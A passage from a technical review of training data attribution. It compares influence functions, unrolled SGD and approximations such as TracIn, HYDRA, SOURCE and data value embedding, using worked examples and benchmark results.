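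In the two-parameter valley, a damping constant of 0.1 halves the predicted shift along the floor. A run of 100 steps would cover only 63% of the distance to the new optimum, so the damped prediction is closer to that run's result than the undamped one.

Statisticians had already found the same relation for the fitted model itself. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on the squared size of the coefficients, with gradient descent that starts at zero and stops early. In a direction with curvature σ, gradient descent with very small steps covers a fraction 1 − exp(−ηmσ) of the distance to the least-squares solution, while ridge regression covers σ/(σ + λ). No single λ makes the two fractions equal in every direction, but λ = 1/(ηm) makes them similar.

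With that choice, they prove that the expected squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for any data and any stopping time. The constant 1.69 is the square of 1.30, the largest possible ratio between the two fractions. The same ratio limits the error of the damped inverse to 23%. The theorem is about how accurately the coefficients are estimated, not the effect of removing an example.

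Ali and colleagues also give an exact version of the equivalence, in which the penalty differs from one direction to another. For the run of 100 steps, the penalty is equivalent to a damping constant of 0.095 at a curvature of 0.01, 0.058 at 0.1, and less than 0.0001 at 1. Stopping early therefore acts as damping in flat directions and has almost no effect in steep ones. Ordinary damping also causes slight shrinkage in steep directions, which is why the table has 0.91 instead of 1 at a curvature of 1.

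### Long training and the leverage correction

As m grows, (1 − ησ)ᵐ tends to zero in every direction where ησ lies strictly between 0 and 2, leaving (1/N) H⁻¹g, the classical influence function. The flattest direction determines how long this takes. At a learning rate of 0.1, the unrolled factor comes within 1% of 1/σ after 44 steps when the curvature is 1, about 4,600 when it is 0.01, and about 460,000 when it is 0.0001.

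For least squares, even this limit differs from the exact leave-one-out effect by Cook's leverage factor, 1/(1 − v). The factor's role in a finite run is easiest to see if both runs use full-batch gradient descent and start from the optimum for all the data. The original run then stays where it is, so the gradient g really is constant. Let H₋ be the Hessian of the average loss after the example's contribution has gone, still divided by N. The deviation after m steps is exactly

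(1/N) (I − (I − ηH₋)ᵐ) H₋⁻¹ g.

This is the closed form with H₋ in place of H. As training continues, it converges to Cook's answer, because H₋⁻¹g = H⁻¹g / (1 − v).

The leverage correction builds up over training and matters only in directions where training has come close to converging. Suppose a model has one parameter with a curvature of 0.01, and one example provides half of that curvature, giving it a leverage of 0.5. Removing the example eventually has twice the effect that the influence function predicts. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, however, the exact factor is 9.76 and the closed form with the original curvature gives 9.52, a difference of 2.5%.

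*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) extends the correction to models such as logistic regression. It divides each example's influence by 1 − h, where h is a generalised leverage, and sums the results over a group of examples. For logistic regression, h = p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x, where p is the predicted probability and H is the Hessian of the total loss. An example that the model classifies with near certainty therefore has little leverage, even if its features are unusual.

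They tested this on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitting the model each time. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effect of removal, while the rescaled version came close to it. The advantage was largest when there were about as many features as examples, or more, as in a task with 2,048 features and 1,800 images. The two estimates agreed when there were many more examples than features or when regularisation was strong, as the leverage formula predicts, since both conditions keep leverage low.

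Rescaling corrects for how removing an example changes its own effect, but not for how removing one example changes the effect of removing another. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that their estimate is close to a Newton step for the whole group if the examples overlap little in the directions that matter for the model. Duplicates break this condition. If a least-squares dataset contains two identical observations, each with a leverage of 0.4, removing both has five times the effect that the ordinary influence function predicts, but rescaling multiplies the prediction by only 1.67.

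### Influence functions when training is random

In a run that converges, the Hessian and the gradients settle down without anyone assuming it. Late in training, the recursion for the deviation then has almost constant coefficients, and its solution approaches the influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about SGD with random batches on losses that need not be convex. They follow the parameters together with the response, which is the derivative of the parameters as the weight of one example falls. The theorem has these conditions:

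- The learning rate falls towards zero, but slowly enough that the sum of all the rates is infinite. The sum of their squares must be finite. A rate proportional to 1/t satisfies both.
- The gradient of the example and the Hessian are bounded and change smoothly, and the parameters and the response stay bounded during training.
- Training converges to local minima. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, the response would be expected to grow without limit.
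- At these minima, the example's gradient has no component in directions of zero curvature, and all other curvatures stay above some positive number.
- Near the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges fast enough that the distance still to go, added up over all remaining time, is finite.

Under these conditions, the response converges with probability one to the influence function at the minimum that the run reaches, plus an unknown component in directions of zero curvature that depends on the run's history. The influence function uses the pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero curvatures and leaves the zero ones at zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper that for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, the unknown component is zero and the two methods agree exactly in the limit.

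The theorem doesn't require a unique optimum. Each random run may end at a different minimum, and the influence function at that minimum approximates how leaving out the example would shift that run's final parameters. Training many models and adding each one's shift to its parameters gives an approximate sample of the models that training without the example would have produced. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call influence functions "secretly distributional" for this reason.

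However, the theorem compares one first-order estimate with another. It does not bound the error of either relative to actual retraining, so the leverage correction and the interactions between repeated removals are still missing. It also doesn't specify how long training must last, and networks with very small positive curvatures may need far more steps than anyone runs.

A second theorem replaces SGD with a simpler model of random training, in which the probability of ending at given parameters falls exponentially with their loss. As the exponential gets steeper, nearly all of the probability concentrates at the lowest loss. In that limit, no other smooth shift of the parameters does better than the influence function at turning the distribution for the full dataset into the one with slightly less weight on the example. The comparison uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much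 two distributions differ. The distribution describes a noisier method related to SGD, so the theorem is relevant to ordinary training only to the extent that the two are similar.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues then compared unrolling with influence functions on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. Across 103 test points, the correlation between the two sets of predictions rose to about 0.9 during training and was higher at lower learning rates. The unknown component in flat directions barely affected the predictions. The listed training setup included momentum and a learning rate that first rose from zero. The theorem covers neither, so the agreement is evidence that the result holds somewhat beyond the conditions assumed in the proof.

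A leave-one-out test used 500 networks trained with different seeds on the full concrete dataset, then retrained without each of four examples in turn. Predicted and actual outputs were almost uncorrelated across individual runs, but the correlation between their means approached 0.9 when averaged over several hundred seeds. The original and retrained networks used independent seeds, so the test measured the average effect of removing an example, not the effect on a particular training trajectory.

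On their conference poster, Mlodozeniec and colleagues state that influence functions performed poorly at leave-one-out prediction because earlier studies used too few samples. The experiment supports the point that too few samples leave the results noisy. But it made its predictions by unrolling rather than with influence functions, and it covered only four removed examples and one test input.

In another experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to remove, to improve an image classifier. Removing one set chosen from scores averaged over ten seeds raised accuracy more than removing a separate set chosen for each seed. They take this as evidence that influence functions predict average effects better than effects on single runs. But averaging also reduces random errors in the scores, so it could improve the choice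 even if the scores were noisy estimates of single-run effects.

The clearest limit appeared when they tested how well each method predicted the variance between runs. They retrained on 20 subsets, each missing 10% of the data, with 50 seeds per subset. Only unrolling captured the changes in variance well. Influence functions did not, although a correct sample from the new distribution would have the right variance as well as mean.

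### What damped influence functions measure before convergence

Bae, Ng and colleagues start from networks as developers actually leave them, with non-zero gradients and a damping term in the formula. They explain the gap between influence functions and retraining by changing the retraining procedure step by step until it matches the formula:

1. Retrain without the example from the original initial parameters.
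2. Start from the final parameters of the original run instead.
3. Add a penalty for moving away from those parameters, which is what damping amounts to.
4. Replace the training loss on the other examples with a penalty for changing the network's predictions, so that the final parameters count as an optimum.
5. Linearise the network and approximate the loss by a quadratic.
6. Solve the resulting linear equations approximately, as practical algorithms do.

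Step 4 leads to the modified problem that influence functions approximate well. Write θₛ for the final parameters, λ for the damping constant, and Dᵢ(θ) for a measure of how far the prediction on example i has moved since θₛ. The problem is to minimise

(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/N) ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖².

For squared error and cross-entropy, the first term is equivalent to training on the network's own predictions as labels. At θₛ, the first and last terms have zero gradient, and the Hessian of their sum is G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. The first-order solution is therefore a shift of (1/N)(G + λI)⁻¹g, which is the damped influence function. This holds even if the network hasn't converged. Bae, Ng and colleagues call the solution to the full problem the proximal Bregman response function. In October 2026, *Steering by Influence* still used it to justify damped influence scores.

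They measured each change by how far it moved the network's outputs on the training data. Steps 2 to 4 caused most of the gap in every kind of neural network they tried, from image classifiers to a small language model. Those steps change the question being answered, while steps 5 and 6 add errors to the answer. For regularised logistic regression, all the differences were small. For the language model, which trained for only ten epochs, step 4 made the largest difference.

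More damping reduced the errors from steps 5 and 6 but increased the difference from step 3. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the error from linearisation, as expected of a first-order method.

Bae, Ng and colleagues also connect damping to a limited number of steps, but they consider further steps from the final parameters, whereas unrolling considers the steps that led to them. If the Hessian and the gradient never change, the two approaches give the same closed form. In a real network they differ, because the curvature and gradients during the earlier steps were different from those at the final parameters.

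Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the poor match with retraining to noise, while Bae, Ng and colleagues argue that influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and both explanations can be right. The 2022 study retrained only once for each deleted example, so noise alone could have produced its low correlations, even if influence functions predicted the average effect perfectly. Neither study tested damped influence functions against single-example effects averaged over hundreds of retrained networks, which would help separate the two explanations.

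Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, use further training as the standard for a user who has only the final model and can't rerun its training. They train the model further with and without an example and take the difference, which removes the effect of the additional training alone. They also average over random orderings of the data.

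On two tasks with tabular data and one with text, they found that methods based on products of gradients could match this measure well at first but became less accurate as further training continued. The closed form explains why. When ηmσ is small in every direction, the unrolled factor is close to ηm in all of them, so the predicted change in a test loss is proportional to the inner product of the two gradients. As training continues, steep directions stop adding to the change while flat ones keep adding to it, so the inner product no longer weights the directions correctly.

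Influence functions stayed accurate for longer in these tests but never matched the best early results of the gradient products. If the Hessian and gradient stayed fixed, influence functions should become more accurate with further training, but in a real network both have probably changed too much by then.

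## Approximating the product in large networks

To first order, removing example j changes an output f by

Σ (η/B) ∇f(θₘ)ᵀ Uₘ₋₁ Uₘ₋₂ ⋯ Uₖ₊₁ gⱼ(θₖ),

where the sum runs over the steps k that used j. For a network with a million parameters, each update matrix has a trillion entries, so nobody multiplies the matrices together. One alternative starts at the right and carries the example's gradient forward through the later steps, which takes a separate vector for every training example. The other starts at the left and carries the gradient of f backwards through the run. A single vector then scores every training example, but only for that output.

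Either way, every step requires a Hessian-vector product, which usually takes two extra backpropagations, according to *HYDRA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021). Going backwards also requires the original run's parameters at every step. One copy of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, takes up half a gigabyte, so storing one for each step of a 10,000-step run would take five terabytes. In 2024, Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of no exact unrolling for a network with more than 300,000 parameters. MAGIC has since computed the product exactly for much larger networks, but it needs a separate pass back through training for each output.

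### Replacing the product with the identity

The crudest approximation treats each update matrix as the identity, so that a displacement never changes after the step that created it. The prediction becomes

Σ (η/B) ∇f(θₘ) · gⱼ(θₖ).

In the one-parameter model, replacing the product with the identity gives a final deviation of −0.1 instead of −0.054, because it ignores how the two later examples bring the runs closer together. With a fixed Hessian, the approximation is accurate only in flat directions. For the earlier run of 100 steps, it gives a factor of 10 in every direction, which is ten times too large at a curvature of 1 and a hundred times too large at a curvature of 10. An example whose gradient lies mostly in steep directions therefore appears far more influential than it is. The approximation also gives an early use of an example the same weight as a late use with the same gradient.

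HYDRA, a method by Chen and colleagues, sets the Hessian to zero except for the part that comes from weight decay. Weight decay, which many training runs use, adds (c/2)‖θ‖² to the loss and therefore cI to the Hessian. Each update matrix then becomes (1 − ηc)I, where η is the learning rate. With c = 0.001 and η = 0.1, a displacement keeps about 90% of its size after 1,000 steps, so the product of the update matrices is close to the identity.

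Dropping the Hessian-vector products cut the time needed to track 20,000 examples through one epoch of a small image network from about 49 hours to 3 minutes. Memory remains a problem, because HYDRA stores one vector the size of the network for each example. For GPT-2 and 50,000 examples, that would take 25 terabytes.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error, but it is too loose to be useful. For a constant learning rate, the bound is LM/c, where L limits the curvature and M limits the size of the exact derivative. With L = 1 and c = 0.001, it allows an error a thousand times as large as M. A one-parameter quadratic loss contradicts their second theorem, which states that the error vanishes if the learning rate decays exponentially. In this counterexample, the curvature is 1, the weight decay is 0.1, the training example's gradient is always 1, and the learning rate starts at 0.5 and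 halves at every step. The exact derivative settles at a size of 0.69 and HYDRA's at 0.97, because the learning rate shrinks too quickly for later steps to correct the early error.

In experiments, HYDRA came much closer to unrolling than the bound suggests. Its ranking of 500 FashionMNIST training images had a correlation of 0.986 with the ranking from unrolling with Hessians, compared with 0.82 for influence functions. This comparison did not involve retraining.

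Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, arrived at a similar formula from a different question. Their method, TracIn, measures how much the loss on a test example fell at the steps that used a given training example. If each batch holds one example, these reductions add up, over the whole training set, to the total fall in the test loss during training. To first order, the share of example j is

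Σ (η/B) ∇f(θₖ) · gⱼ(θₖ),

where f is the test loss. Compared with the identity approximation, only the gradient of f differs: it comes from step k instead of the end of training.

In practice, TracIn evaluates both gradients at a few saved checkpoints, multiplies each inner product by the learning rate and adds up the results. It therefore requires storing a few copies of the network and one gradient per example at each checkpoint. This version ignores the order in which the run used the examples, which Pruthi and colleagues regard as an advantage because another run would use a different order.

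TracIn and leave-one-out retraining can disagree even when TracIn's approximations are accurate. If the training set contains two copies of an image, TracIn attributes a reduction in test loss to both, although removing either one may change almost nothing. Pruthi and colleagues prefer TracIn's result in this case. Bae, Lin and colleagues, citing Schioppa and colleagues among others, object that TracIn's connection to retraining is unclear.

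On MNIST, the first-order estimate of the change in test loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. Pruthi and colleagues also gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and ranked all the images by their TracIn influence on their own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while influence functions and another method found fewer than half. TracIn can therefore find bad labels, but a method can do this without accurately predicting the effect of removing an example.

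### Keeping only the last epoch

Another option, which Hara and colleagues tried when cleaning data, is to keep the update matrices but trace back through only the last epoch, so the sum covers only the last N/B steps. This requires storing one copy of the network for each step of that epoch instead of each step of training, and it reduces the number of Hessian-vector products in the same proportion.

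*Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (2021) goes further and stores only the final parameters, on the grounds that they change little within the last epoch. For 50,000 examples in batches of 32, this replaces 1,563 copies of the network with one. With the parameters fixed, the closed form applies, and the method is nearly the same as a damped influence function. At a learning rate of 0.1, the damping constant would be about 0.0064.

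The shortcut's error depends on the curvature. Suppose a network trains for 20 such epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, with a constant Hessian and gradient. The last epoch accounts for 79% of an example's total effect along a direction with curvature 0.01, but only 6% along one with curvature 0.0001. The shortcut therefore most underestimates the effects that last longest.

Unrolling only the last epoch also can't measure the effect of an example that appeared only early in training, or only in the first of several training stages, as Bae, Lin and colleagues point out. A language model that sees each text once trains for a single epoch, so this shortcut saves nothing.

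### Treating stretches of training as constant

SOURCE, the method of Bae, Lin and colleagues, covers the whole run but replaces most of its details with averages. It divides training into a few segments and assumes that the Hessian and the example's gradient fluctuate around constant averages, H̄ and ḡ, within each one. If a segment has K steps, its product of update matrices is approximately

(I − ηH̄)ᴷ ≈ exp(−ηKH̄).

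The matrix exponential keeps the eigenvectors of H̄ and replaces each curvature σ with exp(−ηKσ). When ησ is small, this is almost equal to the factor it approximates, (1 − ησ)^K. When ησ is above 2, the exponential shrinks a displacement that would really grow.

Within a segment, the uses of an example add up as in the closed form:

r = (1/N) (I − exp(−ηKH̄)) H̄⁻¹ ḡ.

Each later segment then multiplies this contribution by its own exponential, S. With three segments, the prediction for the final deviation is

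δₘ ≈ r₃ + S₃r₂ + S₃S₂r₁.

Suppose the curvature along one direction is 0.01 for the first 50 steps and 0.1 for the next 50, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a constant gradient of 1. The first segment contributes 4.88/N, of which 61% remains after the second segment, and the second segment adds 3.93/N. The total is 6.89/N, while multiplying out all 100 steps gives 6.90/N. A single segment with the average curvature would give 7.69/N, and the influence function at the final parameters would give 10/N.

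Applying the exponential requires the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of H̄. Bae, Lin and colleagues obtain them from EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix and leaves out interactions between layers.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Gauss-Newton matrix has a trillion entries. In a simple fully connected network, the layer's gradient for one example is the outer product of its inputs and the gradient of the loss at its outputs, each a vector with 1,000 entries. If the two vectors vary independently, two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices determine the whole block. One contains the average products of pairs of inputs, and the other contains the average products of pairs of output gradients. Combining their eigenvectors gives the eigenvectors of the block. EK-FAC then corrects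 the eigenvalues by measuring the average squared gradient along each of these eigenvectors.

Bae, Lin and colleagues use six checkpoints, two in each of three segments, so SOURCE stores six copies of the network and takes about six times as long as an influence function with EK-FAC. A faster version first averages the parameters within each segment and takes about three times as long. Neither version requires knowing which training steps used an example.

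### Tests of SOURCE against retraining

The most complete comparison used a three-layer network trained for 20 epochs on about a tenth of FashionMNIST. Bae, Lin and colleagues retrained it on 100 random halves of the data, using several seeds for each half. The table gives the LDS for scores from one original run and for scores averaged over ten original runs.

| Method | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
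| SOURCE | .46 | .53 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | .42 | .48 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | .30 | .45 |
| TracIn | .20 | .21 |
| HYDRA | .16 | .17 |

HYDRA did worst here, even though it used every step of the run and TracIn used only six checkpoints. It did worse than influence functions, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues found. They used a different network, judged the methods against unrolling, and kept the weight decay term, which Bae, Lin and colleagues left out. Whatever the cause, HYDRA's close agreement with unrolling in the earlier experiment did not mean it would predict the effect of retraining well here.

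Bae, Lin and colleagues also tested regression, other image classifiers, text classification and GPT-2. SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task with one original run, and on every task except CIFAR-10 with ten. When they removed a single example instead of half the data, all the methods' scores dropped sharply, probably because noise between runs hides such small effects.

Two further experiments used training that violates the assumptions of influence functions. The first used FashionMNIST and a dataset on the strength of concrete, with 30% of the labels or target values corrupted and only three epochs of training. Influence functions now did worse than TracIn on both datasets, and SOURCE did best. SOURCE also beat influence functions on linear models after three epochs. Since these models have no local minima or changing features, the difference must come from stopping early. It shrank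 as training continued, as the closed form predicts.

In the second experiment, Bae, Lin and colleagues trained networks in two stages and estimated how examples from the first stage affected the final model. One network learned digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees for 20 epochs, then digits rotated by 30 degrees for 10 more. Another learned photos, cartoons and sketches for 30 epochs, then art paintings for 10. Influence functions cannot separate the stages, so the researchers computed them as if the data formed one dataset. For SOURCE they used one segment per stage, so the prediction is S₂r₁. In both the unconverged and the two-stage experiments, SOURCE with one run usually beat the other methods with ten.

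They also removed the training examples that each method ranked as most helpful for a correctly classified test image, then retrained the network to see whether it misclassified the image. Removing the examples SOURCE ranked highest caused more misclassifications than removing those ranked highest by any other method, in tests that retrained up to 1,800 models per method and task.

### How well the assumptions of SOURCE hold

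The approximation replaces the Hessian and gradients in each segment of training with constant averages. Dividing training into three segments usually predicted the results of retraining better than using one, so changes in the Hessian and gradients during training matter. Bae, Lin and colleagues warn that these changes may be drastic when a large language model trains from scratch. More segments would help, but each needs its own checkpoints and curvature estimates.

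SOURCE treats training steps as independent, so it replaces the average of a product with the product of averages, both within and between segments. Bae, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the Hessians at neighbouring steps are correlated, but they do not run an experiment to measure the error from neglecting this.

The correlation matters when curvature differs between runs but persists within each one. Suppose the average curvature along some direction is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the segment is 50 steps long. If the curvature varies independently from step to step, on average 0.5% of a displacement remains at the end of the segment. If the curvature is 0.5 throughout half of the runs and 1.5 throughout the other half, the average is 3.9%, more than seven times as much. SOURCE would then underestimate the influence of examples from earlier segments. Averaging the finished scores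 of several runs, as in the right-hand column of the table, avoids this error because each run then has its own exponential.

SOURCE assumes that training samples batches with replacement, but ordinary training shuffles the data and uses each example once per epoch. The difference is small over 20 epochs. In a one-epoch run, however, each example appears at one specific step, and SOURCE averages over all the steps where it could have appeared.

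EK-FAC's curvature estimate relies on independence assumptions. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested the estimate by replacing it in influence functions. Their algorithm, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it using the Gauss-Newton matrix of random batches, usually for a few hundred iterations. For a convolutional network, this raised the LDS averaged over several runs from 0.25 to 0.6, so the curvature estimate had caused much of the error for that network. ASTRA also works with SOURCE, which relies on the same estimate.

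They traced part of the improvement to low-curvature directions, which were essential for accurate scores. This is consistent with the closed form, in which these directions have the largest factors.

### Carrying the product backwards

Wang, Song and colleagues keep a separate update matrix for every step and simplify the Hessian inside it. In their method, data value embedding, the average outer product of the gradients in a batch takes the place of the batch Hessian:

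Hₜ ≈ (1/B) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

Now write I − Wₜ for the product of all the update matrices after step t. No matrices follow the last step, so W starts at zero there. Including the matrix of step t gives I − Wₜ₋₁ = (I − Wₜ)(I − ηHₜ), and multiplying this out gives

Wₜ₋₁ = Wₜ + η(I − Wₜ)Hₜ.

An example's data value embedding at step t is (η/B)(I − Wₜ)gᵢ, which is the predicted change in the final parameters if the run had skipped it at that step. The outer products make the recursion easy to compute, because η(I − Wₜ)Hₜ is then simply the sum of each embedding times its own gradient. The algorithm therefore starts at the last batch and repeats two operations:

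1. Multiply every gradient in the batch by (η/B)(I − W) to get the embeddings.
2. For each example, add the outer product of its embedding and its gradient to W.

W does not depend on the example being scored or on the output f, so one pass covers the whole training set. The scores for any test example are then the inner products of its gradient at the final parameters with each stored embedding. Adding up a training example's embeddings from all epochs predicts the effect of removing it altogether.

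At full size, W would have as many entries as the Hessian, so Wang, Song and colleagues compress the gradients with random projections and treat each layer separately, as EK-FAC does. For Pythia-410M, a language model trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection, the results took up 171 gigabytes. Computing the embeddings was more than 15 times as fast as LoGRA, an efficient version of influence functions, partly because their method saves gradients that training already computes, while LoGRA has to recompute them at the final parameters.

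The outer products can be a poor substitute for the Hessian. In the one-parameter model, the second derivatives at steps 2 and 3 are 4 and 1, while the squared gradients are 2.56 and 7.51, so the substitution changes the predicted deviation from −0.054 to −0.019. That model uses squared error, for which the two quantities need not match. The substitution is more reasonable for classifiers and language models, where the average outer product equals the Gauss-Newton matrix if the labels occur as often as the model predicts. This condition fails early in training, when predictions are poor.

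Wang, Song and colleagues compared the embeddings with retraining on a small MNIST network trained for three epochs. The rank correlation was high, whether they removed an example from only the last epoch or from all three. Influence functions gave the same scores in both cases, and these were almost unrelated to the true effects.

They then used the embeddings to study when data matters most in the training of Pythia-410M. After adjusting for the learning rate, they found three phases. The first batches had a very large influence on the final model, and influence then stayed low for a long period before rising steadily until the end. They argue that later training can't fully erase the effect of the first batches because gradients are large at the start and shrink quickly. They attribute the low influence in the middle of the run to smaller gradients and the many similar texts that still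 follow.

In a separate experiment that supports this pattern, Wang, Song and colleagues trained the same model on batches chosen for how well their gradients matched those of validation data. Choosing batches this way only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000, which together make up less than half of the run, worked nearly as well as doing so throughout. Choosing them only in the first phase, less than 4% of the run, produced about half of the gain. The embeddings may be inaccurate because they assume plain SGD and Wang, Song and colleagues used them as a proxy for Adam, but this result doesn't depend on their accuracy.

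In another run, GPT-2 trained for three epochs on Wikipedia articles, and the test text was an exact copy of a training text about a military video game. After the first epoch, a training text about the history of war scored highest. The identical training text scored highest only after the second and third epochs. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute its lower score after the first epoch to its position in that epoch, which fell in the period of low influence.

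### Comparisons from 2026

Researchers still use TracIn and SOURCE. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (November 2026) ran SOURCE on CIFAR-10 with the original three segments and six checkpoints, alongside TracIn and influence functions. Two other 2026 studies compare SOURCE with newer methods on language models.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (*Bergson*, June 2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and computed the LDS from 400 retrained models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*dattri-LLM*, September 2026) used a stricter test. They trained three language models for 16 steps on 512 short texts, then repeated the run 50 times, each time leaving out one text and changing nothing else. For each of 64 validation texts, they computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss.

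The table also includes TrackStar and AdamW-influence. TrackStar is a compressed version of influence functions. AdamW-influence is an unrolling method designed for the AdamW optimiser, and the version in the table uses a random subset of each gradient's entries.

| Method | GPT-2, LDS (Quirke and colleagues) | GPT-2, one text removed (Liu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, one text removed | OLMo-3-7B, one text removed |
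|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | .98 | .83 | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW-influence | – | .76 | .64 | .63 |
| SOURCE | .39 | .77 | .28 | out of disk space |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | .26 | .66 | .43 | .40 |
| TrackStar | .18 | .52 | .33 | .37 |

On GPT-2, SOURCE beat influence functions in both studies. The gap between its score and MAGIC's in the first column probably overstates SOURCE's errors, because SOURCE predicts an average over runs, and a score of .98 is hardly possible unless the retrained models share the randomness of the original run.

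On the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B, SOURCE did worse than every other method that fitted into memory. It was also the slowest, taking nearly eight hours for the 64 validation texts, compared with just over an hour for influence functions in the same software library. Liu and colleagues don't explain the low score. The test was unfavourable to SOURCE on both Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2, because each text appeared exactly once in a run of only 16 steps. SOURCE's averages over segments therefore covered few steps, and the position of a text in the run mattered. SOURCE still did well on GPT-2, so the larger model must have added some other difficulty.

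Neither study evaluated TracIn, HYDRA or data value embedding, although Liu and colleagues' library includes the first and the last. Quirke and colleagues advise users to choose the method closest to exact unrolling that their computing resources allow. The results for GPT-2 support this advice, but on Qwen2.5-1.5B the influence function was a better choice than SOURCE, which needs more computing resources.

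## Computing the product exactly by going back through training

Carrying the gradient of the output f backwards through the training run computes its product with the chain of update matrices exactly, without forming any of the matrices. Each step only multiplies a vector by a matrix, which gives another vector of the same length.

### One backward pass scores every example

Write u for the vector carried backwards. Hara and colleagues start with u = ∇f(θₘ) and then go back through the training steps, repeating two operations at each step t:

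1. For every example j in the batch, add (η/B) u · gⱼ(θₜ) to the example's score.
2. Replace u with u − ηHₜu.

When the pass reaches step t, u already includes the update matrices of all later steps, as the product formula requires for an example used at step t. An example used in several epochs has one term for each use.

In the one-parameter model, let f be the prediction for x = 1. This prediction equals θ, so u starts at 1.

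| Step | Example | u | Gradient on the example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 3) | 1 | −2.74 | −0.274 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 0.9 | −1.6 | −0.144 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.54 | −1 | −0.054 |

Each score is 0.1 times u times the gradient. The last score equals the deviation found earlier by training the model twice. A single pass gives the effect of removing each of the three examples. The scores are exact because the loss is quadratic and the run uses each example once.

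The vector u is also the gradient of the final output with respect to the parameters at that point in training. The value 0.54 means that raising the parameter by 0.1 just after the first step would raise the final prediction by 0.054.

### Multiplying by a Hessian without forming it

The second operation uses the product Hₜu, which software can compute by differentiating twice. It first computes the gradient of the batch loss and takes its inner product with u, which gives a single number that depends on the parameters. It then differentiates that number, holding u constant, to get Hₜu. In the two-parameter valley, the gradient is (10a, 0.1b). For u = (1, 1), the inner product is 10a + 0.1b, and its gradient is (10, 0.1), which equals the Hessian times u.

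This takes a few lines of code, and the memory it needs grows with the number of parameters instead of its square. The total time grows in proportion to the number of training steps and the batch size, as in training. But each step takes longer than a training step, because it runs backpropagation through a calculation that already contains backpropagation. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put the number of operations at two to three times that of an ordinary backward pass. Their implementation also needs 32-bit arithmetic and cannot use the specialised software, such as FlashAttention, that speeds up ordinary training.

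### Running training in reverse

The backward pass needs the parameters of every training step, in reverse order. Hara and colleagues save them during training, along with the learning rate and the list of examples in each batch. Their CIFAR-10 network trained on 40,000 images for 20 epochs in batches of 64, so tracing the whole run required saving 12,500 copies of its parameters.

Four years earlier, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, had done without the copies by running training in reverse to reconstruct the earlier parameters. They wanted the derivative of the validation loss with respect to training settings, such as a separate learning rate for every step, which requires the same backward pass.

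Going back through training works for SGD with momentum, which moves the parameters along a running average of past gradients, called the velocity. The final velocity gives the last move, and subtracting that move from the final parameters recovers the previous parameters. The gradient at those parameters can then be used to compute the previous velocity, and the process repeats. Plain SGD has no velocity, so undoing a step would require the gradient at the previous parameters, which are still unknown.

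The reversal fails on a real computer. Each training step multiplies the velocity by a number below 1, such as 0.9, and rounding discards the last digits of the result. Going backwards means dividing by 0.9 at every step, which magnifies a rounding error about 38,000 times over 100 steps. Maclaurin and colleagues found that the reversed run ended far from the true starting point and usually overflowed. They regard the problem as fundamental because training ideally brings many different starting points to the same optimum, so it has to discard information about where it started.

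They solved this by storing exactly the information that each step discards. They represented parameters and velocities as integers and replaced multiplication by 0.9 with division by 10 and multiplication by 9, keeping the remainder of the division. With efficient packing, the remainders take about 0.15 bits per parameter per step, about 200 times less than the 32 bits needed for a full copy. For GPT-2 and 10,000 steps, this would reduce storage from five terabytes to about 24 gigabytes.

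Maclaurin and colleagues optimised settings for networks trained for 100 steps. They also treated training data as a setting and used the derivatives to turn ten blank images into a training set for recognising digits. The method did not spread to large networks. According to Engstrom and colleagues, it needs a fixed-precision number format that large-scale training does not support, and it does not work with optimisers that cannot run in reverse.

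*Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) gave a backward procedure for any iterative training algorithm, reversible or not. Unless training is run in reverse, the earlier parameters must be stored or recomputed. The paper also studied a forward procedure, which carries one vector per hyperparameter instead of storing the training history.

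### Saving a few states and replaying the rest

Engstrom and colleagues' REPLAY algorithm recalculates the earlier parameters by training forwards again from a saved state, which consists of the parameters and anything else the optimiser stores, such as a velocity. If all randomness is fixed, this reproduces every later state exactly.

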